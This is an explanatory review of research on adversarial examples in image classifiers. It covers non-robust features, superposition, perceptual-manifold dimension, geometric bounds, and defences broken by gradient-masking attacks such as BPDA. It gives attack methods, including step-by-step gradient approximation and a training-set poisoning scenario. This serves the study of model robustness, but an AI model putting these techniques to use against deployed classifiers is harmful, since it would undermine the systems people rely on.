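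This result is strong evidence that useful, non-robust features exist and that ordinary networks rely on them. It doesn't measure how much of a network's 95% accuracy depends on them, because the perturbed images also contain visible features that match a different class from the assigned label.

### A training set without non-robust features

In the companion experiment, the researchers removed the non-robust features and tested whether ordinary training then produced a more robust network. They used an adversarially trained network, which should rely mostly on robust features. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and altered its pixels until the network's last hidden layer gave nearly the same output for both images. They then gave the altered image the training image's label. Features that the robust network ignores still come from the unrelated image, so they no longer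 predict the label.

They also built a comparison set in the same way from an ordinary network. The images in this set mostly look like the unrelated starting images, so the labels seem wrong to a person. The table shows the results on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set under two L2 bounds.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
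| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, images matched to the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, images matched to the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at the smaller bound from 4.5% to 48.2%. The vulnerability therefore comes at least partly from the data, not entirely from the architecture or the training procedure. But the network remained much less robust than the adversarially trained one, and the method needs an adversarially trained network first.

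### Why perturbations would transfer

These features would also explain transfer. Two networks trained on photographs of the same classes will probably learn many of the same faint patterns, because those patterns predict the label in both training sets. A perturbation that adds a "deer" pattern both networks have learned would then push both toward the label "deer".

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures on the relabelled next-class images made with the ResNet-50 and measuring their accuracy on ordinary photographs. They also trained each architecture normally and attacked it with perturbations from the ResNet-50. The architectures that were most accurate after training on the relabelled images were also the easiest to fool. That fits the explanation, though five architectures are a small sample.

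### The replies in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several replies to the paper, with answers from its authors.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that robust features account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random labels. A perturbation can slightly strengthen a robust feature of the target class, and a network can learn from even this slight signal when the visible content is unrelated to the label. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted the point in *Discussion and Author Responses* and said that it was one reason for the next-class version. There, the robust features still strongly indicate the original class, and a small perturbation can't reverse them. The 63.3% and 87.9% in the first table therefore overstate what non-robust features can do alone, but this objection doesn't apply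 to the 43.7% and 64.4%.

Eric Wallace argued that the new network might be copying the old one through its labels. He showed that a network can also learn from an ordinary network's mistakes on unaltered images. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this is close to their own claim. If a network labels a horse "frog" because the background is green, a second network trained on that label can learn that green suggests a frog, which is often true. Such copying helps on real photographs only if the copied features are useful.

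A third reply presented adversarial examples without the useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained one ResNet-18 as the target and ten more as a comparison group. The attack minimised the sum of two losses:

loss(target network, wrong class) + average loss(other ten networks, correct class)

The perturbation has to fool the target while the other ten networks keep giving the right answer. If a pattern really suggests "deer", the ten should respond to it too, so the second term penalizes the attack for using it. Nakkiran then tried the perturbations on a newly trained network and repeated the next-class experiment with them.

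| Attack | Fools the target | Transfers to a new network | Accuracy after relabelled training, correct labels | Same network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack fooled its target almost every time but rarely transferred to other networks, and a network trained on its wrongly labelled images learned nothing useful about ordinary photographs. So a network also has weaknesses that other networks don't share. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that exploit such weaknesses "adversarial bugs". These perturbations may still contain some features, though. The second loss term pushes each image towards its correct class,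 so a perturbed cat may contain extra "cat" patterns. Training on that image with the label "deer" would then help to produce the high scores on shifted labels.

Nakkiran also built a task in which non-robust features seem to play no part. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 plus a little noise, and 10% of the images have wrong labels. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, and changes of 0.01 per pixel were then enough to alter its prediction on almost every test image. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

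Engstrom and colleagues answered that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing bugs therefore won't remove the vulnerability. They also saw support for their account of transfer, because the perturbations that didn't transfer were the same ones a new network learned nothing from. When they added these perturbations to their comparison of the five architectures, the result fell on the same trend line.

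They were less convincing on which features a network prefers. They pointed out that their network scored 43.7% on the correct labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones. Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary L-infinity perturbations and got the opposite order, with 23.7% on the correct labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones. Whether a network learns more from the perturbation or from the visible animal evidently depends on the attack and the training settings.

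Nakkiran also criticized the definition of a non-robust feature as vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes a related case, a feature made by adding a useful robust part to a useless fragile part. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition includes such mixtures, but argued that their experiment rules them out as the explanation. An attack would reverse only the useless part and leave the useful part attached to the wrong label, so a network trained on such images would do badly on real photographs. The experiment therefore supports a stronger claim than the definition expresses.

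Nakkiran also considered what would happen if someone perturbed every training image towards the next class but left the correct label in place. By the symmetry of the experiment, a network trained on these images would assign 43.7% of ordinary test images to the class before their own, mistaking cats for birds and dogs for deer. Nobody looking through the training set would notice anything wrong.

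### Networks that learn without labels

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are useful for anything other than learning from labels. They used the matching method to build robust and non-robust training sets, and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The others were self-supervised, which means that the network learns from the images alone:

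- In contrastive learning, it learns to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image.
- In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden patches.
- In diffusion, it removes added noise.

The researchers then trained a simple linear classifier on each network's outputs and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. On Tiny-ImageNet, which contains small images in 200 classes, the ratio for the non-robust set was 0.645 with labels but 0.074 with contrastive learning.

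Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Their results support this but don't overturn the original claim, which concerns networks trained with labels. A faint pattern that only helps predict "deer" is of little use to a network that has to fill in missing patches. Self-supervised networks also have non-robust features of their own. A dataset built by attacking a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy with contrastive learning and 18.7% with labels.

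The finding does limit the explanation of transfer. Perturbations computed to raise the contrastive loss reduced classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while perturbations computed on the classification loss reduced it to 0.8%. Perturbations also transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways. Training two networks on the same kind of photographs is therefore not enough to make them share their weaknesses.

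Li and colleagues also retested the companion experiment with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. Under the original L2 bound of 0.5, the robust training set still gave 18.9% robust accuracy, close to the 21.9% first reported. Under an L-infinity bound of 4/255 it gave 12.4%, and a similar set gave 0.2% with contrastive learning. Cleaning the data thus helps against the attack it was designed to counter, but it doesn't make networks robust in general.

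### More features than dimensions

Another possible cause of adversarial examples is how networks store features. A layer with 20 units outputs 20 numbers, so it has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other. If it has to represent 100 features, some of their directions must overlap, and a change in one feature shows up faintly in others. This arrangement is called superposition, and the unwanted effect is interference. Superposition works well when only a few features are active at a time, because the network can learn to ignore small amounts of interference.

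An attacker can activate many features at once. Suppose a feature's direction overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, and the attacker may change every feature by at most 0.1. Changing the feature itself moves its reading by 0.1. Changing the 50 others in the right directions adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the total change is 0.6, six times the effect of changing the feature alone.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. The networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition formed. The paper drew no firm conclusion about how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

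Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment to 100 features and 20 hidden units. When they made the features sparser, so that fewer were active at a time, the networks stored more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training had the opposite effect, reducing the number of features stored per unit. In these small networks, then, changing either superposition or robustness changes the other.

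Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could only vary a classifier's robustness and measure superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of features on a long learned list, on versions of ResNet-18. The autoencoders worked better on the more robust versions, which suggests that those versions have less superposition. In the network's last stage, clean images activated 126 features on average, images altered in a single step activated 128, and images altered by projected gradient descent activated 351. These results fit the account, but adversarial training changes a network in many ways, and the measure can't separate superposition from the other changes.

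Gorton and Lewis also suggest an explanation for the relabelling experiment: perturbations combine interfering parts of circuits that are useful in themselves, so a network trained on them learns something useful. They didn't test this, and it doesn't fully explain the result. They describe the features under attack as unrelated to the target except through interference, and a network that learned to connect unrelated features with "deer" would not obviously get better at recognising real deer.

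Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived which perturbation should work best. In a simple linear network, let w be the direction that stands for each class. To turn class s into class t, the attacker should change the inputs for any class i in proportion to

wᵢ · (wₜ − wₛ)

which measures how far class i's direction overlaps with the difference between the other two. The perturbations that projected gradient descent found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 means the same direction and random directions score about 0. When the researchers gave the network as many dimensions as classes, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts.

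The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the input features varied independently, networks trained from different random starts arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. This is compatible with the non-robust features explanation, since in both accounts regularities in the data make networks alike.

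The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output, and compared the predicted pattern of interference between classes with the actual effect of each perturbation. The correlation was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer, but that network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With ten units, clean accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation was 0.16. Strong weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer. Arora et al. (2026), in their review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that evidence from deep networks is more indirect, because it consists of correlations with the final layer and doesn't identify the features inside the network. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial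 examples, and don't rule out other causes.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tried to combine the two accounts in a small network of the same kind. The data had 30 strong features to represent robust ones and 70 faint features to represent non-robust ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 faint features, even at settings where ordinary training kept all 100. This suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. But the set-up makes this outcome likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the faint ones, and the attack could change the input by up to a tenth of the average size of the whole input. By a rough calculation, that is about five times the largest value a faint feature could take, so the attack could swamp any of them. The network also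 only had to reconstruct its input, so dropping a faint feature never led it to misclassify an image.

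## Measuring everything a network accepts as a cat

The experiments so far start from particular photographs and look for errors close to them. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) asked how much of the space of all possible images a network would confidently label "cat". For standard networks, they found such images almost anywhere they looked, and nearly all of them look like static to a person. They argue that this causes adversarial examples, because if the images a network accepts as cats fill most of the space, some of them must lie close to any photograph of a dog.

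### The perceptual manifold

Salvatore and colleagues call the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class its perceptual manifold for that class. (A manifold is a curve or surface generalised to any number of dimensions.) For a class c, it contains every image x that meets the condition

p(c | x) > 0.9

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c, and x can be any combination of pixel values between 0 and 1. For ImageNet they lowered the threshold to 0.8. An earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive* (2022), had already looked at the effective dimension of such high-confidence regions.

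Nobody can list all the images in this set, so the researchers collected up to a million samples from it. They started each sample from noise, with every pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 1, and changed it in gradient steps until the probability of "cat" passed 0.9. The procedure resembles projected gradient descent but has no norm bound, so the image can change by any amount.

### Counting the dimensions

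A set of samples can lie in a space of 3,072 dimensions and still vary in only a few of them. The participation ratio measures how many directions carry a substantial part of the variation. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances of the samples along D perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix), the ratio is

(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

For images with only three pixel values, variances of 1, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 3²/3 = 3, and variances of 1, 1 and 0 give 2²/2 = 2. Variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.2²/1.02, or about 1.4, because most of the variation runs along one direction.

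The table compares the ratio for the sampled images with the ratio for real photographs of the same class.

| Network and class | Dimensions of the image space | Participation ratio, sampled images | Participation ratio, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CIFAR-10 network, average class | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP on CIFAR-sized images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
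| Standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, nine classes | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP at full size, "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP at full size, a string of random letters | 150,528 | over 135,000 | no such photographs |

A second method, which compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 dimensions for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for photographs. The network's figure is only a lower bound because the number of samples needed for an accurate estimate grows exponentially with the dimension.

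CLIP has no fixed list of classes, so Salvatore and colleagues required a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 between the image's embedding and the prompt's. Ordinary photographs score only about 0.3 on a simple prompt such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. The sampled images therefore score about twice as high as real photographs, yet they all look like noise. The prompt of random letters gave a set about as large as the one for bedrooms, so the size of the set has little to do with the meaning of the words.

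The "exponential misalignment" in the paper's title refers to volume. If each direction allowed only two distinguishable settings, 10 directions would give 1,024 different images, and the number of images from 3,060 directions would have 922 digits.

### Why a large set lies close to every image

Salvatore and colleagues illustrate the link to adversarial examples with a simple shape. They replace the perceptual manifold with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that extends in d of the D directions and has its centre at a random point. They then pick a random image and calculate its expected squared distance to the ellipsoid:

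(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is a typical radius of the ellipsoid (the root mean square of its radii). The 6 appears because two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average once the difference is squared. In each direction where the ellipsoid has no extent, the image stays that far off, whatever point on the ellipsoid comes closest. In the other directions, the ellipsoid can reach towards the image and remove most of the difference.

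With D = 3,072 and d = 10, the first term is about 510, close to the 512 expected between two random images. With d = 1,536, it is 256. In the researchers' simulation the squared distance fell from about 500 for flat ellipsoids to about 50 for those that extend in every direction. (With the radii they used, the formula gives about 11 for the last case. It treats the ellipsoid as a ball, which probably makes it too optimistic about the short axes.)

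A squared distance of 50 is small compared with 500, but a real attack moves an image much less. Changing all 3,072 values by the usual 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3. The model shows that sets with more dimensions come closer to everything else, but not that they come close enough for an invisible perturbation to reach them.

### A test on 18 networks

If the argument is right, networks with better robust accuracy should have perceptual manifolds with fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues measured 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, most of them adversarially trained, with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70% at 8/255. The dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although none of these networks was trained to reduce it. A similar trend appeared on ImageNet.

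Even the most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250, which is 25 times the figure for photographs. Most of their samples still looked like noise, except in some of the classes with the lowest dimension. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, a person can recognise the samples for horse, dog and deer, which had ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Salvatore and colleagues call these cases "sparks of alignment". But even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance.

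The second prediction was that a random image would lie further from a perceptual manifold with fewer dimensions. The researchers measured how far each noise image had moved before the network accepted it. The squared distance was about 600 for the manifolds with the fewest dimensions and fell towards zero for those with the most. When they started from photographs and aimed for "truck", the distances were slightly shorter, but the order of the networks was the same.

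### How much the measurements prove

Both predictions held, but the evidence is correlational, so a lower dimension could be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause. A direct test would be to train a network to have a lower-dimensional perceptual manifold, without showing it any attacked images, and then attack it.

One of the 18 networks also fits the account poorly. Its robust accuracy is 43%, yet its participation ratio for "frog" is 3,016, or 98% of the maximum. If a ratio that high put a frog image within 8/255 of every photograph, an attacker could turn almost any picture into a "frog", and robust accuracy would be close to zero. So the dimension alone can't determine how robust a network is.

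Starting from noise also makes the participation ratio harder to interpret. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction, so its own ratio is close to 3,072. If a small change is enough to make the network classify a noise image as a cat, the finished sample is still mostly the original noise and has nearly the same ratio. This seems to have happened with the standard network, because the variances of its samples cluster around 0.1, close to the 0.083 of the starting noise. The ratio of 3,060 then mainly shows that almost any noise image needs only a small change to be accepted as a cat. The measured dimension and the measured distance therefore partly reflect the same thing, so their correlation is weaker support than it seems.

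The confidence threshold may also exaggerate the drop in dimension. Standard networks often assign correct labels with more than 95% confidence, while the robust ones assign them with only 60% to 70%, even on test images. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore much stricter for a robust network and excludes many ordinary photographs of cats.

The comparison with people is also uneven, because Salvatore and colleagues counted every image that the network accepts but, for people, only photographs from a dataset. People also recognise cats in drawings, in silhouettes and in photographs with faint noise on every pixel. The noisy photographs alone extend at least slightly in all 3,072 directions, but the variance in most of these directions is so small that it barely affects the participation ratio. Nobody has sampled the full set of images that people would call a cat, so its dimension is unknown. The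 set surely excludes nearly all of the static that standard networks accept. That supports the claim that people and networks differ enormously, but not a ratio of 3,060 to 10.

The paper is most useful for showing how many images networks accept that are far from any photograph. Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to faint predictive patterns in photographs, but such patterns don't obviously explain why a network classifies static as a bedroom.

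### Errors on two concentric spheres

Earlier geometric explanations considered the number of dimensions in the data or in the image space. Salvatore and colleagues consider their quantity more useful because training can change it. The older arguments have the advantage of being proven for every possible classifier if the data meet certain conditions.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, invented a task simple enough to analyse completely. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to identify the sphere. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It then classified 20 million new random points without error.

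An attack still found errors by moving a point along its sphere, so the correct label could not change. On the inner sphere, it reached an error after an average distance of only 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These adversarial examples are valid data points, which contradicts the idea that networks fail only on inputs unlike anything in their training data.

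Gilmer and colleagues proved that errors on a sphere can't stay far from the other points. Suppose a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong. The best way to keep these errors away from everything else is to gather them into a single cap around one pole. But almost all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, so even a cap that covers 1% of the surface has to reach nearly that far. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is therefore at most about

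Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a bell curve has a share μ of its area left. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. With one error in a million, it is 0.21. A classifier has to make 10,000 times fewer errors to double the distance.

The bound does not limit a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier exists for this task. The researchers trained a simpler network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, and with enough data it separated the spheres perfectly. When trained on a million points, the same type of network had an estimated error rate far below one in a billion, but its boundary was in the wrong place along more than 300 of the 500 axes. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) builds a robust classifier for the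 spheres in a different way, and notes that copying the label of the nearest known point fails on the outer sphere.

The theorem doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so it would also apply to a person who sometimes made mistakes sorting these points. It doesn't cover how people see photographs, because photographs don't lie evenly on a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues checked how much this matters on MNIST by constructing an artificial set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. For a real network with a 0.7% error rate, the average distance to an error was 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore allows much more robustness than ordinary training produces, without any improvement in accuracy.

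### Whether adversarial examples are inevitable

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended this kind of argument to the cube of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They consider any classifier and any class that the classifier assigns to at most half of the cube. An image drawn from that class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance ε of an image with another label, with a probability of at least

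1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε)

U is the highest density the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1, and the formula gives 99.97% for ε = 1. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, an ε of 1 is less than 2% of the distance between opposite corners.

Real classes are far from evenly spread, and the result is very sensitive to this. Suppose the images of a class filled only half of the range of each pixel value. U would then be 2 to the power of 3,072, and the formula would give no guarantee until ε reached about 18, compared with the usual L2 bound of 0.5. Photographs occupy a much smaller part of the cube than this example assumes. Shafahi and colleagues list the concentration of the data as one way to avoid their theorem's guarantee. Another is a classifier that may answer "don't know", though an attacker could then push images into the "don't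 know" region.

They also showed that having many dimensions doesn't by itself make a task vulnerable. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST digit with a 2 by 2 block of identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions and doubles the image's L2 norm. They proved that the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier also exactly doubles, so the task is no harder to defend. In experiments, enlarged digits with 3,136 dimensions were much harder to attack than CIFAR-10 images with 3,072, with or without adversarial training. They attribute the difference to the greater complexity of the CIFAR-10 images. They consider it ill-posed to ask whether adversarial examples are inevitable, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

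The theorem covers any rule for assigning labels, including human judgement. If photographs met its conditions at 8/255, changes of that size would alter people's answers too. The perturbations that fool networks mostly don't change people's answers, so photographs probably don't meet the conditions, and the theorem can't explain why networks fail where people succeed. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises the related objection that arguments of this type rely on most points of a high-dimensional region lying near its edge, and fail if natural images sit near the middle.

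### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked with real networks and photographs. They added Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel value by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and measured the share μ of noisy copies that a network got wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, this share fixes the distance from the clean image to the nearest error:

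distance = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23, away from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away, about 24 times as far.

The researchers tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find. Most images came close to the prediction. The largest deviations were in an adversarially trained network, where errors were further away than predicted. For a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula put the nearest poodle at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that could aim for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. The formula, which assumes a flat boundary,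 can therefore give the right order of magnitude for one wrong label while a different label has a much closer error.

Ford and colleagues also gave a result that does not assume a flat boundary. For any classifier that gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of all the noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This applies to people too, to the extent that they label the same image the same way every time. If they misread one in a million noisy images at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy images must lie within 0.48 of one they would misread, which is inside the usual L2 bound. The result covers only images that are already noisy, so it implies nothing about people's answers on clean photographs.

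The link also suggests that training against one kind of error should help against the other, and to some extent it does. Adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 network better in noise, and training on heavy noise made it moderately more robust to attacks, a more favourable result than Sutton and colleagues found. Errors in noise are still hard to remove. A network trained on noisy images with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of them correctly, but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise. The link isn't universal. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small perturbations but did no better in noise, and on CIFAR-10 adversarial training reduced accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from about 85% to 55%.

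### Networks with random weights

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, make assumptions about the network rather than about the images, as the results on spheres, cubes and noise do. They consider convolutional networks that choose between two classes by the sign of a single output and whose weights are all random, as they are before training. They prove that, for any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, one gradient step of constant length flips the answer with a probability of at least 95%. If most of the input values are well away from zero, the step is shorter than the input by a factor of about the square root of the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-sized image, the step would be around 2% of the image's length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the architecture.

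In a simplified version of the proof, the input moves along the gradient of the output. With high probability, the output has absolute value at most a, and its slope at the starting point is at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C, the slope changes by no more than C/3, so it stays at or above 2C/3. Moving the input that far in the direction that pushes the output toward zero therefore changes the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the output changes sign.

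The proof requires a fixed number of layers, layers that don't widen much from one to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes the standard unit that outputs zero below a threshold. It also doesn't cover trained networks, only networks with random weights, which haven't learned to give correct answers. It shows that this kind of sensitivity is present before a network has seen any data, so training doesn't have to create it but may fail to remove it. The theorem has no bearing on human vision, since nobody has shown that the brain resembles a convolutional network with random weights.

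## Defences that passed their own tests and were then broken

Researchers have published hundreds of papers on defending image classifiers against adversarial examples. Many of the proposed defences did well in their designers' tests but failed once other people attacked them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. A common reason is gradient masking. Most strong attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can stop them by making the gradient useless, even if it removes none of the adversarial examples.

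### How a defence can hide the gradient

One way to hide the gradient is to multiply all of a network's scores by a large number. Multiplied by 100, scores of 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "ship" become 300, 100 and 0. The highest score stays the highest for every image, so the decision boundary doesn't move. But softmax now gives "dog" a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The probability of "cat" becomes exactly 1 and the slope of the loss becomes zero for every pixel, so projected gradient descent has no direction to follow.

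Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that a standard attack made a published CIFAR-10 network look more robust than it was. The network's clean accuracy was 81.3%. An attack on the usual cross-entropy loss only reduced this to 79.7%, while an attack on a different loss reduced it to 41.2%.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways in which the design of a defence can hide the gradient:

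- **Shattered gradients.** The defence includes a step with no useful slope, such as rounding, or one that causes numerical errors.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The defence changes the image or the network at random each time, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defence passes the image through a network many times. If each of 100 passes halves the slope, the final slope is about 10³⁰ times too small to be useful. If each pass doubles it, the slope is too large by the same factor.

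### Replacing the blocked step

To compute a gradient, a program runs the image forward through the network and then works backwards from the loss to the pixels, multiplying together the slopes of each step. If any step has a slope of zero, the whole product is zero. Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which leaves the forward pass unchanged but replaces that step in the backward pass with a similar function that has a useful slope.

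For example, a defence might round every pixel value down to a multiple of 32 to wipe out small perturbations. With an ε of 8, an attacker can raise a red value of 120 to 128 at most. The attack on this value goes as follows:

1. In the forward pass, 120 becomes 96, and the network classifies the rounded image.
2. In the backward pass, the true slope of the rounding step is zero, because 121 also becomes 96. The attacker treats the step as if it returned its input unchanged, which gives it a slope of 1. The gradient at the rounded image then shows whether to raise or lower the red value.
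3. If the answer is to raise it each time, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The first three moves have no effect on the network, but at 128 the rounded value jumps from 96 to 128.

If f is the network's loss and g is the rounding step, the attacker approximates the gradient of f(g(x)) with the gradient of f at g(x).

The rounding has turned a change of 8 into a change of 32. It blocks other changes. For example, a value of 110 can only be raised to 118, which still rounds down to 96. If pixel values are spread evenly, a quarter of them are close enough to reach the next multiple of 32. The average increase is then a quarter of 32, or 8, the same amount the attacker could have added without the defence.

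The replacement can also be more complex. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Each digit jumps from zero to one when the pixel value crosses a threshold, and Athalye and colleagues replaced that jump with a gradual ramp in the backward pass. BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack because each step is only approximately right. If the replacement is also used in the forward pass, the attack is much less effective or fails completely.

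To attack defences that use randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. One such defence resizes and pads each image at random, and its designers had dismissed a broader attack of this kind as "computationally impossible".

The table compares the designers' results with those of Athalye and colleagues, who kept to the perturbation limits that the designers had set.

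| Defence | Accuracy the designers claimed | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding the image from clean patches (ImageNet) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which uses an image generator to clean the input (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |

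Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two used forms of adversarial training, and their claims held. One of the seven combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding, and it was less robust than adversarial training alone, which kept 47% accuracy under attack. The combined network had been trained against a weak attack and couldn't withstand a stronger one.

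The paper also lists five signs that a defence may be masking its gradients:

- One-step attacks work better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger bound doesn't make attacks more successful.

One of these signs had already appeared in the original tests of thermometer encoding. Perturbations transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

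### Thirteen defences, most with adaptive tests

An adaptive attack is one designed for the particular defence under test. Almost no papers on defences included one in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) nevertheless broke all 13 recent defences they examined, without inventing any new techniques. Many of the designers had tested their defence with an attack that had broken an older one, but had not adapted the attack to their own.

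k-Winners-Take-All, one of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested, is designed to hide the gradient. In each layer it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs survive, so the loss jumps between flat stretches and the gradient is valid only over a very short distance. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope over a wider area, using 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of each image. Their attack reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version on CIFAR-10 from the claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

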